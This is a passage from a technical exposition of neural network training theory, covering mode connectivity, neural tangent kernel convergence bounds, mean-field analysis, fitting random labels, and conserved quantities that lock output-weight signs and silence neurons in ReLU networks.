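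This result links connectivity to the ability of small networks to memorise data. For ReLU networks, it reduces the required width from order N, the number of training examples, to order √N in each of the last two hidden layers. With 50,000 examples and one output, 896 neurons in each of these layers satisfy the width condition. Half of the neurons in the last hidden layer must also be able to fit the data nearly as well as all of them once the output weights are readjusted. The conditions on the earlier layers are milder. In the paper's experiments, dropout stability held for sufficiently wide networks on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10 and for networks of moderate size. In those cases, the path of Kuditipudi and colleagues had a high loss, but the new construction still found low-loss paths.

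### Straight lines after reordering

A small example shows why the loss can be high on the straight line between two good networks. Let A compute |x| with two ReLU neurons whose input weights are 1 and −1, and let B have the same neurons in the opposite order. All output weights are 1. Halfway between A and B, both input weights are zero, so the network outputs zero everywhere. If we reorder B's neurons to match A's, the two networks coincide and the barrier disappears.

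Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most SGD solutions can be joined by a straight line with no barrier after their neurons are suitably reordered. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of its two ends. Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture with three ways of finding a good ordering. The first pairs up neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second compares only the weights and usually takes seconds to a few minutes. It works through the layers one at a time, because finding the best match for all layers together is NP-hard. The third trains the ordering directly to lower the loss halfway along the line, which gives the best results but is very slow.

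Ainsworth and colleagues used these methods to join two separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 by a straight line with no barrier. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, reordering reduced the barrier but did not remove it. The lines also had barriers early in training, which disappeared only gradually. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed weight settings that no reordering can join by a barrier-free line. Whether reordering can remove the barrier therefore depends on which solutions SGD finds, not just on the architecture.

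For linear networks with invertible square weight matrices, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that any two zero-loss solutions can be connected by a zero-loss path after suitably reordering their hidden neurons. This works for the same reason as in Nguyen's two-neuron example, where swapping the neurons flips the sign of a determinant, which no zero-loss path can do.

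Most of the evidence concerns pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes the claim that every pair has some suitable ordering of units from the stronger claim that a single ordering of each network works for all the others at once. Existing experiments supported only the weaker claim. But for three networks, the loss barriers shrank as the width grew, which is some evidence that the stronger claim may hold for wide networks.

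### Generative and contrastive models

Nearly all of these experiments used image classifiers. Yao and colleagues instead tested a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions. They trained two copies of each model from different random seeds and looked for a path between the copies.

Their method moves a few layers at a time towards the second network, rescales the weights to restore their original spread, and then retrains briefly to lower the loss again. Building a path on a single graphics card took 59 hours for the diffusion model and 77 hours for NanoCLIP. They compared their method with that of Draxler and colleagues.

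| Measure along the path | Draxler and colleagues' method | Yao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, highest training loss | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion model, highest test loss | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| NanoCLIP, highest training loss | 6.69 | 0.09 |
| NanoCLIP, lowest training accuracy | 5% | 95% |

For NanoCLIP, the older method found only a path with very high loss, even though a low-loss path existed. The path a search finds gives only an upper limit on the barrier, so failing to find a low-loss path doesn't show that the barrier is high.

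The diffusion model's path stops slightly short of the second network, and crossing the remaining gap in a straight line raised the training loss to at most 0.038. Models in the middle of the path had about the same training loss as those at its two ends, but generally produced worse images by a standard measure of quality. The study tested only one pair of networks for each model, so the results show that such paths can exist outside classification, but not how common they are.

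### Flat paths between failed runs

All these searches start from networks that training has already found. Equally flat paths can also join two failed runs. Suppose that every neuron in two ReLU networks outputs zero on all the training data, so that neither network can learn. We can shrink the first network's output weights to zero, change its input weights to those of the second, and then grow the output weights to match. The output on the data stays at zero throughout, so the loss never changes, even if other weights would fit the data perfectly.

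Shevchenko and Mondelli's theorem also allows for this. It bounds how far the loss along the path rises above the losses of the two end networks, and it holds even after a few steps of training, when both networks may still have high loss.

These experiments look for paths between trained networks, so they can't show whether a path leads to a representable function that no run reaches. They also sample only some of the solutions that fit the training data, and others may perform badly on new inputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that for any width of ReLU student network, there is a data set generated by a two-neuron teacher network for which some global minima are not connected by any path of zero loss.

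## When gradient descent provably fits the data from a random start

To prove that training reaches a low-loss network, theorists have to follow gradient descent from the random start, because low-loss paths between trained networks do not explain how training reached them. They can do this for very wide networks, partly because a solution lies very close to the starting point.

### A solution next to every start

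Amari (2020), in *Any Target Function Exists in a Neighborhood*, shows this with elementary geometry. Take a two-layer network whose m hidden neurons keep their random input weights, so that only the list u of output weights can change. As in the two-layer recipe, the outputs on the N training inputs are Fu, where F has one row per example and one column per neuron. The output weights start as independent draws with variance 1/m, so a typical one has size 1/√m and the whole list has length about 1. Let r be the list of errors at the start, target minus output. The shortest change to u that removes all of them is

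Δu = Fᵀ(FFᵀ)⁻¹r

Each entry of the N-by-N matrix FFᵀ is a sum over m neurons, so the matrix grows in proportion to m and its inverse shrinks like 1/m. Each output weight therefore only has to change by order 1/m, and the vector of all m output weights moves a distance of order 1/√m.

Suppose there is one training example, every neuron outputs 1 or −1 on it, and the network's output is too low by 1. With 10,000 neurons, each output weight starts at about 0.01 or −0.01 and needs to change by 0.0001, upwards if its neuron outputs 1 and downwards if it outputs −1. Together, these changes raise the network's output by 1. The starting weights are 100 times larger than the changes, but their contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so the starting output is also about 1 in size.

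Only N of the m directions in which u can move affect the outputs on the training set. A random point on a sphere of radius 1 in m dimensions has a coordinate of typical size 1/√m along each of those N directions. Along these directions, every random start is near the centre, and so are the solutions for all bounded targets. Amari extends the estimate to networks that train all their weights, including deep ones, by treating the output as linear in small weight changes.

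In the theorem, the "function" of the paper's title is only a list of N numbers, the network's outputs on a fixed set of training inputs. The proof keeps N fixed while the width m grows. Amari estimates that for large N each weight must change by an amount of order N²/m, and that the argument fails once N exceeds about √m. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would therefore require a width of about 2.5 billion. Amari suggests that equally small weight changes might approximate a smooth target at every input, but leaves that to a separate proof.

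If the hidden weights stay fixed, gradient descent with small enough steps finds this nearby solution. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of F, so training never moves u in a direction that leaves the outputs unchanged, and the total change in u converges to Δu. When all the weights train together, F changes during training, and a proof has to bound that change.

### The neural tangent kernel

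Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, describe training by its effect on the outputs. For two inputs x and x′, add up over all the weights

K(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂θₖ)(∂f(x′)/∂θₖ)

This is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a gradient step that corrects the output at x′ also changes the output at x. With squared error ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² and gradient flow, the list r of errors on the training examples obeys

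dr/dt = −Kr

where K now stands for the N-by-N matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If K stayed constant, this would be a linear equation. The part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ would decay like e^(−λt), and the smallest eigenvalue would set the speed of the slowest part. A smallest eigenvalue above zero would guarantee that the training loss goes to zero.

K depends on the weights, but Jacot and colleagues prove that as the widths grow, it approaches a fixed matrix and stays there for any fixed training time. This matrix depends only on the inputs, the depth, the activation function and the scale of the random start. They multiply the sum over each layer's m neurons by 1/√m and draw the initial weights with variance 1. In wider networks, each neuron's activity changes less during training, but the combined effect of these changes on the output does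 not shrink. In the limit of infinite width, the network behaves like a model that is linear in its weights, so training it amounts to solving a convex problem.

The proof assumes an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which excludes the ReLU. For distinct inputs on the unit sphere, the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel is positive if the activation function is not a polynomial. This can fail for a polynomial of fixed degree because it generates only a finite-dimensional space of functions of the input.

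### A finite width and a rate

Infinite width leaves open how wide is wide enough. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, answer this for the two-layer ReLU network

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x)

Each output weight aᵣ is randomly set to 1 or −1 and stays fixed, and the entries of each wᵣ start as standard Gaussian draws. The inputs have length 1 and the targets are bounded. In this network, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) is xᵢ·xⱼ times the fraction of neurons that are active on both examples. As the width grows, this fraction tends to (π − θ)/(2π), where θ is the angle between the two inputs. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) gives the same formula.

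Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix. Du and colleagues show that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. They then prove that if the width is at least of order

N⁶ / (λ₀⁴δ³)

then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared length of the error list under gradient flow is at most e^(−λ₀t) times its starting value.

The proof compares two distances. The first is how far the neurons can move before K changes too much. A neuron switches on or off for an example x only if its weights w cross the plane w·x = 0, so a neuron that moves at most R can switch only if it started within R of that plane. With Gaussian initial weights, each neuron starts that close with probability at most 2R/√(2π). The smallest eigenvalue of K therefore stays above λ₀/2 as long as no neuron moves further than about δλ₀/N².

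The other distance is how far the neurons need to move to fit the data. While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the error decays exponentially, so each neuron moves a total distance of at most order N/(λ₀√(mδ)). This bound shrinks as the network gets wider, but the allowed distance does not depend on the width. Setting the two equal gives the width in the theorem. Beyond that width, no neuron moves far enough to push the eigenvalue below λ₀/2, so the error keeps decaying exponentially.

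With a single training example at x = 1, about half of the neurons are active, so K is about 1/2 and the error decays like e^(−t/2) at any large width. To correct an error of 1, each active neuron's weight has to move by about 2/√m. With 10,000 neurons that is 0.02, while the starting weights have typical size 1. Only the active neurons that start within 0.02 of zero and move toward it switch off, about 0.4% of the total.

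Inputs that are almost parallel make the guarantee much weaker. For two inputs at right angles, λ₀ is 1/2. At an angle of 1° it is about 0.0029, so the guaranteed rate is 175 times slower and the factor 1/λ₀⁴ is almost a billion times larger. Gradient descent can quickly correct an error that the two examples share, but it is slow to correct a difference between their errors because the network responds almost identically to both inputs.

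Du and colleagues prove a similar bound for gradient descent with a step size η of order λ₀/N². Each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, so reaching an accuracy ε takes on the order of (N²/λ₀²) log(1/ε) steps. For the training loss, this establishes all four claims, from the existence of a solution to reaching it in feasible time, as long as λ₀ is not tiny. Training both layers together under gradient flow gives the same rate at a slightly larger width. In their simulations, which used random targets and 1,000 random inputs of 1,000 numbers each, wider networks converged faster, had fewer neurons switch on or off, and stayed closer to their starting weights.

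For 1,000 examples at right angles to one another, the required width N⁶/λ₀⁴ is 1.6 × 10¹⁹, before any allowance for δ or constant factors. Later proofs need much less. *Gradient Descent can Learn Less Over-parameterized Two-layer Neural Networks on Classification Problems* (2019) lists a result that needs a width of order N⁴, and notes that for classification a power of a logarithm is enough if the classes meet a separability assumption. *Quadratic Suffices for Over-parametrization via Matrix Chernoff Bound* (2019) reduces the exponent of N to 2 under extra conditions on the data. The early bounds for deep networks were much larger. *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* (Zou and Gu, 2019) cites N²⁴ as an example, then proves that a smaller width is enough, including for SGD.

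### Convergence without convexity

Spurious local minima still exist at these widths, as the constructions for almost every activation function show. They do no harm because none of them lies in the region that training crosses. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, express this through a variant of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which they call PL*. A loss whose lowest value is zero satisfies it in a region if, for some μ > 0, every point there has

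½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL

If ‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μL for some μ > 0, the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. Gradient flow lowers the loss at the rate ‖∇L‖², so this condition also gives L(t) ≤ e^(−2μt)L(0) and limits the length of the path to at most √(2L(0)/μ). The condition therefore only has to hold in a ball of that radius around the start. With squared error L = ½‖r‖², where r is the vector of errors on the training data, ‖∇L‖² equals rᵀKr. Here K = JJᵀ, and J is the Jacobian of the network's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights. So μ can be the smallest eigenvalue of K in the ball.

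Convexity can't replace PL* here, because the loss may not be convex even near a solution. For example, the loss ½(uw − 1)², with two weights u and w, is zero on the curve uw = 1 but positive halfway between any two points on it, so it isn't convex in any neighbourhood of a solution. It does satisfy PL* in any region that stays away from the origin, where the gradient vanishes and the loss is 1/2, with μ equal to the smallest value of u² + w² in the region. *Fit without fear* (2021) concludes more generally that convexity, even locally, cannot be the basis for analysing such systems.

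The argument works for the training loss but not, in this form, for the population loss. A network with P weights has a kernel matrix of rank at most P, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero once there are more than P inputs. Safran and colleagues' result on spare neurons concerns a similar condition, which fails near perfect solutions.

### Neurons as a distribution

In the kernel regime the neurons barely move because of the factor 1/√m. If each of m neurons shifts its contribution by s in a helpful direction, the output changes by about √m·s, so shifts of order 1/√m are enough. In the mean-field regime the factor is 1/m, so the output changes by only about s, and each neuron has to move a distance that doesn't shrink with the width. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) links the two regimes by putting an adjustable factor α in front of the average over neurons. Setting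 α = 1 gives the mean-field case, and a large α leads to the kernel limit.

With the factor 1/m, a network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends only on their distribution μ over weight space. The output is linear in μ, so an error function that is convex in the output is also convex in μ. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) explains why this convexity does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum. Moving along the straight line between two distributions removes neurons in one place and creates them in another, but training can only move neurons continuously. For example, if every neuron starts with the same weights, gradient flow gives them all the same velocity, and the network always computes the function of a single neuron.

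Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, avoid such traps with a condition on the starting neurons. Sigmoid neurons meet it if their output weights start at zero and their input weights and biases cover every possible value. For activation functions like the ReLU, every continuous path in weight space from a small sphere to a larger one around it must meet a starting neuron. A uniform distribution over a sphere between the two satisfies this, but no finite set of neurons can, because a path can always pass between the neurons.

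Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden (2018), in *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks*, give an argument that shows what the coverage is for. Let g(w) be the average product of the network's error, output minus target, and the output of a neuron with input weights w. With time suitably scaled, gradient flow changes a neuron with output weight u according to

du/dt = −g(w),  dw/dt = −u∇g(w)

If training converged while g was still positive somewhere, some neurons would be near the point where g is largest, because the flow preserves coverage at every finite time. Their output weights would fall steadily until they became negative. The neurons would then move towards the peak of g while their output weights kept falling, which contradicts convergence. The same reasoning applies where g is negative. So g must be zero everywhere, which means that no neuron correlates with the error, and universal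 approximation then implies that the error is zero.

This argument depends on the output weight. Mei and colleagues give an example without output weights in which SGD can fail, even though the starting weights are Gaussian and so can take any value. A network of 800 neurons, whose activation function falls before it rises, is trained to separate two Gaussian clouds with the same centre but different spreads. SGD ends at a low or a high loss depending on the scale of the starting weights.

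Chizat and Bach's theorem assumes that the distribution of neurons converges and concludes that the limit is a global minimum. Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden make the same assumption because they can't rule out that some neurons' weights grow without bound, although they don't expect this from most starts. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-layer ReLU-networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) weakens the assumption. It also covers ReLU networks directly, whereas Chizat and Bach had to rewrite the weights to avoid jumps in the gradient. It proves that the loss tends to its lowest possible value exactly when g tends to a single limit.

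In one direction of the proof, if the limit of g were not zero, the average squared size of the weights would grow exponentially, but a general bound shows that it grows more slowly than linearly. The theorem also requires a smoothly spread input distribution and a technical regularity condition that can fail with eight or more inputs. A finite training set is not smoothly spread, so the theorem concerns the population loss.

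None of these theorems gives a sufficient finite width. Mei and colleagues bound the gap between a network trained by SGD and its infinite-width limit. At a fixed training time T, the gap shrinks like 1/√m if the steps are small enough, but the constant grows like e^(CT), and the convergence theorems put no limit on T. Mei and colleagues also prove that SGD converges to near the best penalised loss if it adds random noise to each step and penalises large weights. The time needed does not depend on the width, but their proof suggests it can grow exponentially with the number of weights per neuron.

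| | Kernel regime | Mean-field regime |
|---|---|---|
| Factor in front of the sum | 1/√m | 1/m |
| Distance each neuron moves | Of order 1/√m | Does not shrink with width |
| Condition on the start | Independent Gaussian weights | Neurons cover every direction |
| Sufficient width | Polynomial in N and 1/λ₀ | None given |
| Convergence | Proved, with a rate | Assumed, unless SGD adds noise |

Small experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks with two-dimensional neurons to match a target made of four neurons. A network with 5 neurons failed, but those with 10 and 100 succeeded. On several synthetic problems, training all the weights needed only slightly more neurons than the target had.

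### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether training can fit any list of outputs on real networks. They replaced the label of every CIFAR-10 training image with one of the ten classes chosen at random, and trained with the same settings as for the original labels. The table compares runs without explicit regularisation, which used neither altered copies of the images nor a penalty on large weights.

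| Network | True labels: training accuracy | True labels: test accuracy | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing is right 10% of the time. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, and the networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels and 0.11% accuracy on the test images, without new tuning.

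Unsurprisingly, suitable weights exist. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2N + d weights that fits any N outputs. It projects the inputs onto one direction and places a fold just before each projected point. Each neuron then affects only the points beyond its fold, so we can solve for the output weights one at a time. In their experiments, SGD from an ordinary random start also found such a fit, but AlexNet with a penalty on large weights failed to converge on the random labels.

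The last network in the table is a two-layer ReLU network, the kind most of the theorems describe. Its 512 neurons are far fewer than the 50,000 that the landscape theorems need for this training set, let alone N⁶, which is about 10²⁸. But it has 1.2 million weights, about 24 per image. In realistic networks, the number of weights is a large multiple of N but the width is not, and *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists this mismatch as an open problem.

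*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that a network limited to simple functions would have had a high training error on random labels. This counts against the classical statistical explanation for good test results, which is a limit on what the network can fit. The networks also don't behave as if their weights hardly moved. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that VGG16 networks pre-trained on random labels can afterwards do better or worse on new images, and attributes the worse results to specialisation in the later layers.

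### The function between the training points

Each network in the table fit both sets of labels almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was between 50% and 86% after training on one set and about 10% after training on the other. A guarantee that the training loss goes to zero applies equally to both sets.

In the kernel regime, the training method does determine the function at other inputs. If f₀ is the function at the random start and r the list of starting errors, then training ends at

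f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ K(x, xᵢ)(K⁻¹r)ᵢ

so the kernel decides how each correction spreads to inputs outside the training set. A different kernel gives a different function. Du and colleagues note that training only the hidden layer and training only the output layer both reach zero training loss, but the two learned functions differ.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) uses this correspondence to study how well wide networks predict new data. Wide networks in this regime have the same weaknesses as kernel methods. Adding training points can force the network close to a chosen function everywhere, but the number needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A grid with ten values for each of ten inputs has 10¹⁰ points, and Du and colleagues' bound would require a width of at least 10⁶⁰ to fit them. Neighbouring grid points are also nearly parallel, which makes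 λ₀ small and the bound larger.

Chizat and Bach observe that a network needs exponentially many neurons if only its output weights train. Wojtowytsch argues that the kernel regime is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks, because linear models, unlike neural networks, cannot avoid this exponential growth. For some targets, such as parity functions, training the hidden weights too does not help. Training from very small weights, which takes a network out of the kernel regime, can fail even to fit the N training points.

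## Output signs that gradient flow cannot change in ReLU networks

In two earlier examples, a ReLU neuron got stuck partly because gradient flow kept the difference between the sum of its squared input weights and its squared output weight constant. Gradient flow keeps this difference constant for every ReLU neuron, whatever the training data. In a network with a single output, this can make some functions unreachable before training begins.

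### The conserved quantity

Take a hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight u. Rescaling them to αw and u/α, for any positive α, leaves the function and the loss L unchanged. The derivative of L with respect to α is therefore zero, and at α = 1 this means

w·∂L/∂w − u ∂L/∂u = 0

Under gradient flow, it follows that

d/dt (‖w‖² − u²) = −2(w·∂L/∂w − u ∂L/∂u) = 0

The quantity c = ‖w‖² − u² stays at its initial value throughout training. A bias counts as one more input weight, and if the neuron has several outputs, u² becomes the sum of the squared output weights.

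This derivation assumes the loss has a gradient, which may not exist when an example lies exactly on a neuron's fold. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that the law still holds there for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of any depth. According to *Keep the Momentum* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2024), a two-layer ReLU network has one such law for each hidden neuron, and no others hold for every dataset.

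### Neurons with a locked sign

If c is negative, then u² = ‖w‖² + |c|, so |u| is always at least √|c|. This means u can never pass through zero, so it cannot change sign. Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino (2024), in *Topological obstruction to the training of shallow ReLU neural networks*, call such neurons pathological, though "locked" is more descriptive.

If c is positive, u can cross zero, but only when w has length √c. With two inputs, the points (w₁, w₂, u) with a given positive c form one connected surface, shaped like a cooling tower. For a given negative c, they form two separate bowls, one above u = 0 and one below.

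When c is zero, the two bowls touch at the point where all the neuron's weights are zero, but gradient flow can't pass through it. The speed of u is at most a constant times ‖w‖, which here equals |u|, so |u| can shrink no faster than exponentially and can't reach zero in finite time. The single neuron with targets 1 and −3 had c = 0.

If a neuron has only one input and no bias, a positive c instead keeps its input weight from changing sign, because w² can't fall below c. That is why the weight that started at 2 in the example with two ReLU neurons could never become negative.

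Locking does not change what the network can represent. Nurisso and colleagues show that rescaling can give a neuron any value of c, as long as its input and output weights are both nonzero. The restriction comes from the output signs. With l locked neurons, the weight settings that share the starting values of c split into 2ˡ disconnected pieces, one for each combination of signs. Many of these pieces contain the same functions, because we can swap two neurons and rescale them to restore the values of c without changing the function. Only the number of positive signs matters, so the pieces fall into l + 1 groups. For example, ten locked neurons give 1,024 pieces in 11 groups.

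In the worst case, every output weight is positive and cannot change sign. The network's function is then a sum of nonnegative convex functions, so it is also nonnegative and convex. Without an output bias, such a network can't come close to −|x| at any width, although two neurons with unrestricted signs can represent this function exactly.

### Two neurons and a negative target

To test this, Nurisso and colleagues trained two ReLU neurons without biases to compute −(x₁ + x₂) from 8,000 random points in the unit square. Since the inputs are never negative, one neuron with input weights (1, 1) and output weight −1 is enough. They drew random weights, rescaled each neuron so that its c was −0.1 or 0.1, and controlled the signs of the output weights. A step size of 0.01 kept c within 1% of its starting value.

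In the run that failed, both output weights started positive and both values of c were −0.1. Neither output weight could fall below √0.1, about 0.32, so the network's output could never be negative. Its lowest possible mean squared error was 7/6, reached by outputting zero everywhere. Exact solutions with the same values of c exist for the other three sign combinations. For example, one neuron can have input weights of 0.83 and an output weight of −1.21 while the other outputs zero on the data.

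In the run that succeeded, both output weights again started positive, but the second neuron had c = 0.1. Gradient descent pushed its output weight down through zero, and the network learned the target.

The failed run did not start in a spurious valley. From any start with two positive output weights, we can reduce both weights to zero, which never raises the loss because the outputs are positive and the targets negative. We can then set the first neuron's input weights to (1, 1) without changing the output, and lower its output weight to −1, which brings the loss from 7/6 to 0. The loss never rises along this path, but gradient flow can't follow it. Gradient flow keeps c negative, and a neuron whose output weight is zero has c = ‖w‖² ≥ 0.

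### The breast cancer experiment

Nurisso and colleagues also trained two-layer networks on a two-class breast cancer dataset. They varied the width and the number of neurons with positive c, and averaged the test loss over 100 random starts for each setting.

| Neurons with positive c | Width 4 | Width 16 | Width 64 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
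| All | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

In narrow networks, the number of unlocked neurons matters more than their share of the total. With four unlocked neurons, the loss was between 0.42 and 0.45 at every width from 4 to 9. At width 9, the loss fell from 0.69 with no unlocked neurons to 0.49 with three and 0.27 with nine. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because the paper gives no error bars and two sets of runs with the same setting (four neurons, all unlocked) had losses of 0.45 and 0.41.

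A loss of 0.69 is about the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of a network that outputs zero and so assigns each class a probability of one half. Locked signs do not fully explain a loss this high. If the signs were random, a network with 256 locked neurons would have many of each sign and could raise the output for one class and lower it for the other. Even if every output weight had the same sign, some neurons could respond to one class and not the other, which would bring the loss below 0.69. Probably many neurons stopped responding to the data altogether.

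### How often a random start locks a neuron

Two recipes for random starts are standard. The Kaiming recipe draws the input weights with variance 2/d and the output weights with variance 2/m, where d is the number of inputs and m the width. On average ‖w‖² is then 2 while u² is only 2/m, so locked neurons are rare in wide layers unless there are very few inputs. Nurisso and colleagues give the chance of at least one locked neuron as 1 − F(m)ᵐ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the F-distribution with 1 and d degrees of freedom. For two inputs this simplifies to 1 − (1 + 2/m)^(−m/2). The formula gives these chances:

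| Inputs | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 2 | 60% | 63% | 63% |
| 3 | 41% | 19% | 7% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.02% | Below 0.001% |

Under Xavier initialization, with variances 2/(d + m) for the input weights and 2/(1 + m) for the output weights, widening the layer does not eliminate locked neurons. With 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons, about 1% start locked. Nurisso and colleagues conclude that the chance of creating a locked neuron falls quickly with width under common initializations, but their formula doesn't support this for Xavier initialization, or for Kaiming initialization with one or two inputs.

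A few locked neurons do little harm, though. In the Xavier example, about 990 neurons can still change sign, and the ten or so locked ones usually include both signs. Even in a network of only 20 neurons, all locked, the chance that their random signs all agree is about one in 500,000. The convergence proof for very wide two-layer ReLU networks fixes every output weight at 1 or −1, and gradient descent still fits the data. Locked signs are an obstacle only if the target needs more neurons of one sign than the network starts with. Starting with output weights small enough that c is positive for every neuron avoids the problem.

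### Several outputs and more layers

With two or more outputs, no output weight's sign is fixed. A negative c then requires only that the neuron's vector of output weights have length at least √|c|, so one weight can pass through zero while another grows to compensate. The obstruction therefore applies only to networks with a single output, which are common in regression and two-class classification.

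Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to deep networks in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*. If a fully connected network has several inputs, one output and at least two neurons in every hidden layer, only the neurons in the last hidden layer can have locked output signs. They tested this on a network with 10 layers and half a million weights, trained to add two numbers between 0 and 1. They compared starts that differed only in the last layer's output weights. Training failed when these were all negative and the values of c were negative too. The same combination prevented a network with three hidden layers from learning to tell whether a handwritten digit is at least 5, which it learned easily from other starts. The researchers chose the signs deliberately in both experiments, so the results show that the obstruction can occur in deep networks,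 but not that random starts often cause it.

In networks with irregular connections, a neuron's own c may not be enough to tell whether its output weight can change sign. In one of the paper's examples, the combined output of three hidden neurons leaves through a single weight v. When we add up c over the three neurons, the weights between them cancel, because each is an output weight of one neuron and an input weight of another. The total is the sum of the squared weights entering the group minus v². If it is negative, v can't reach zero.

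In this example the total is θ² − 2, where θ is the starting value of one weight. With θ = 1 the total is −1, so v could not change sign and the network failed to learn −(x₁ + x₂). This happened even though v leaves a neuron with c = 3, which on its own would suggest that v can change sign. With θ = √3 the total is 1, and the network learned the function.

### Finite steps, momentum and weight penalties

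The conservation law is exact only for gradient flow. A gradient descent step of size η changes c by

η²(‖∂L/∂w‖² − (∂L/∂u)²)

because the terms proportional to η cancel. Covering a given stretch of training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total drift is roughly proportional to η. Small steps therefore keep the law approximately true. When Du, Hu and Lee trained a three-layer ReLU network for 10,000 steps, the sum of squared weights in each layer grew from about 0.1 to about 43, and the three sums still ended within 1 of one another. Larger steps can change c substantially, or carry an output weight straight over zero.

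Practical training departs from gradient flow in other ways. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that finite step sizes, momentum and weight decay all break the law. They derive equations for how the formerly constant quantities change, and confirm them on a VGG-16 network. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. Marcotte and colleagues prove that no conservation law remains for two-layer ReLU networks trained with momentum, and their computations found none for deeper ones. The popular optimiser Adam also uses past gradients, so the law does not constrain it.

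Breaking the law does not always unlock the sign. Suppose that we add the penalty (λ/2)(‖w‖² + u²) to the loss, which is the usual form of weight decay. Under gradient flow the penalty shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so

dc/dt = −2λc,  c(t) = c(0)·e^(−2λt)

With weight decay, c changes, but a negative c stays negative at every finite time. The output weight still can't pass through zero, so weight decay alone does not fix the failed run with two neurons.

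## Silent neurons and early alignment

Unlike a neuron with a locked output sign, a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every training example cannot learn. Such silent, or dead, neurons reduce the range of functions that training can reach. Very small starting weights can have a similar effect, because they make the neurons turn towards a few shared directions before the network has fitted anything.

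### Why a silent neuron stays silent

In the one-input example, gradient descent never moved a neuron that output zero. With more examples, a neuron's gradient is a sum over the examples on which it is active, so a silent neuron's gradient is still zero. The inputs to the first hidden layer never change, so a silent neuron there stays silent.

Adam updates weights using running averages of past gradients. *A Piecewise-Linear Activation Function for Implicit Neural Representations* (2026) points out, for another activation function with flat regions, that if a neuron falls silent during training with Adam, its weights keep changing until those averages fade. A neuron that is silent from the start has no past gradients, so Adam does not change its weights. In deeper layers, a silent neuron may still become active because its inputs change as the layers below it train.

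Recovery may still be rare in practice. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) tracked 1,000 neurons with gradients below a small threshold in an agent that learns by trial and error. None rose back above the threshold as training continued, and the paper proposes resetting such neurons.

### How often a random start silences neurons

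Suppose the inputs lie between −1 and 1, and a neuron's weight w and bias b are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The neuron is silent on the whole interval if b < −|w|, which happens with probability 1/4. A layer of 100 such neurons therefore starts with about 25 silent ones, whatever the scale of the weights.

With more inputs, a neuron is silent on the whole range only if its bias is negative and larger in magnitude than the sum of all the |wⱼ|. For ten inputs between −1 and 1, fewer than one neuron in 70,000 starts silent. If the biases start at zero, the inputs on which a neuron outputs zero form a convex cone with its tip at the origin (*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*). A neuron can then be silent only if all the data lie on one side of a plane through the origin.

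Depth adds a worse failure. For any given input, all m neurons in a layer are off with probability 2⁻ᵐ, as in the one-input example, and then nothing passes to the layers above. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) bounds the chance that this happens somewhere in a network of L layers by

1 − (1 − 2⁻ᵐ)ᴸ

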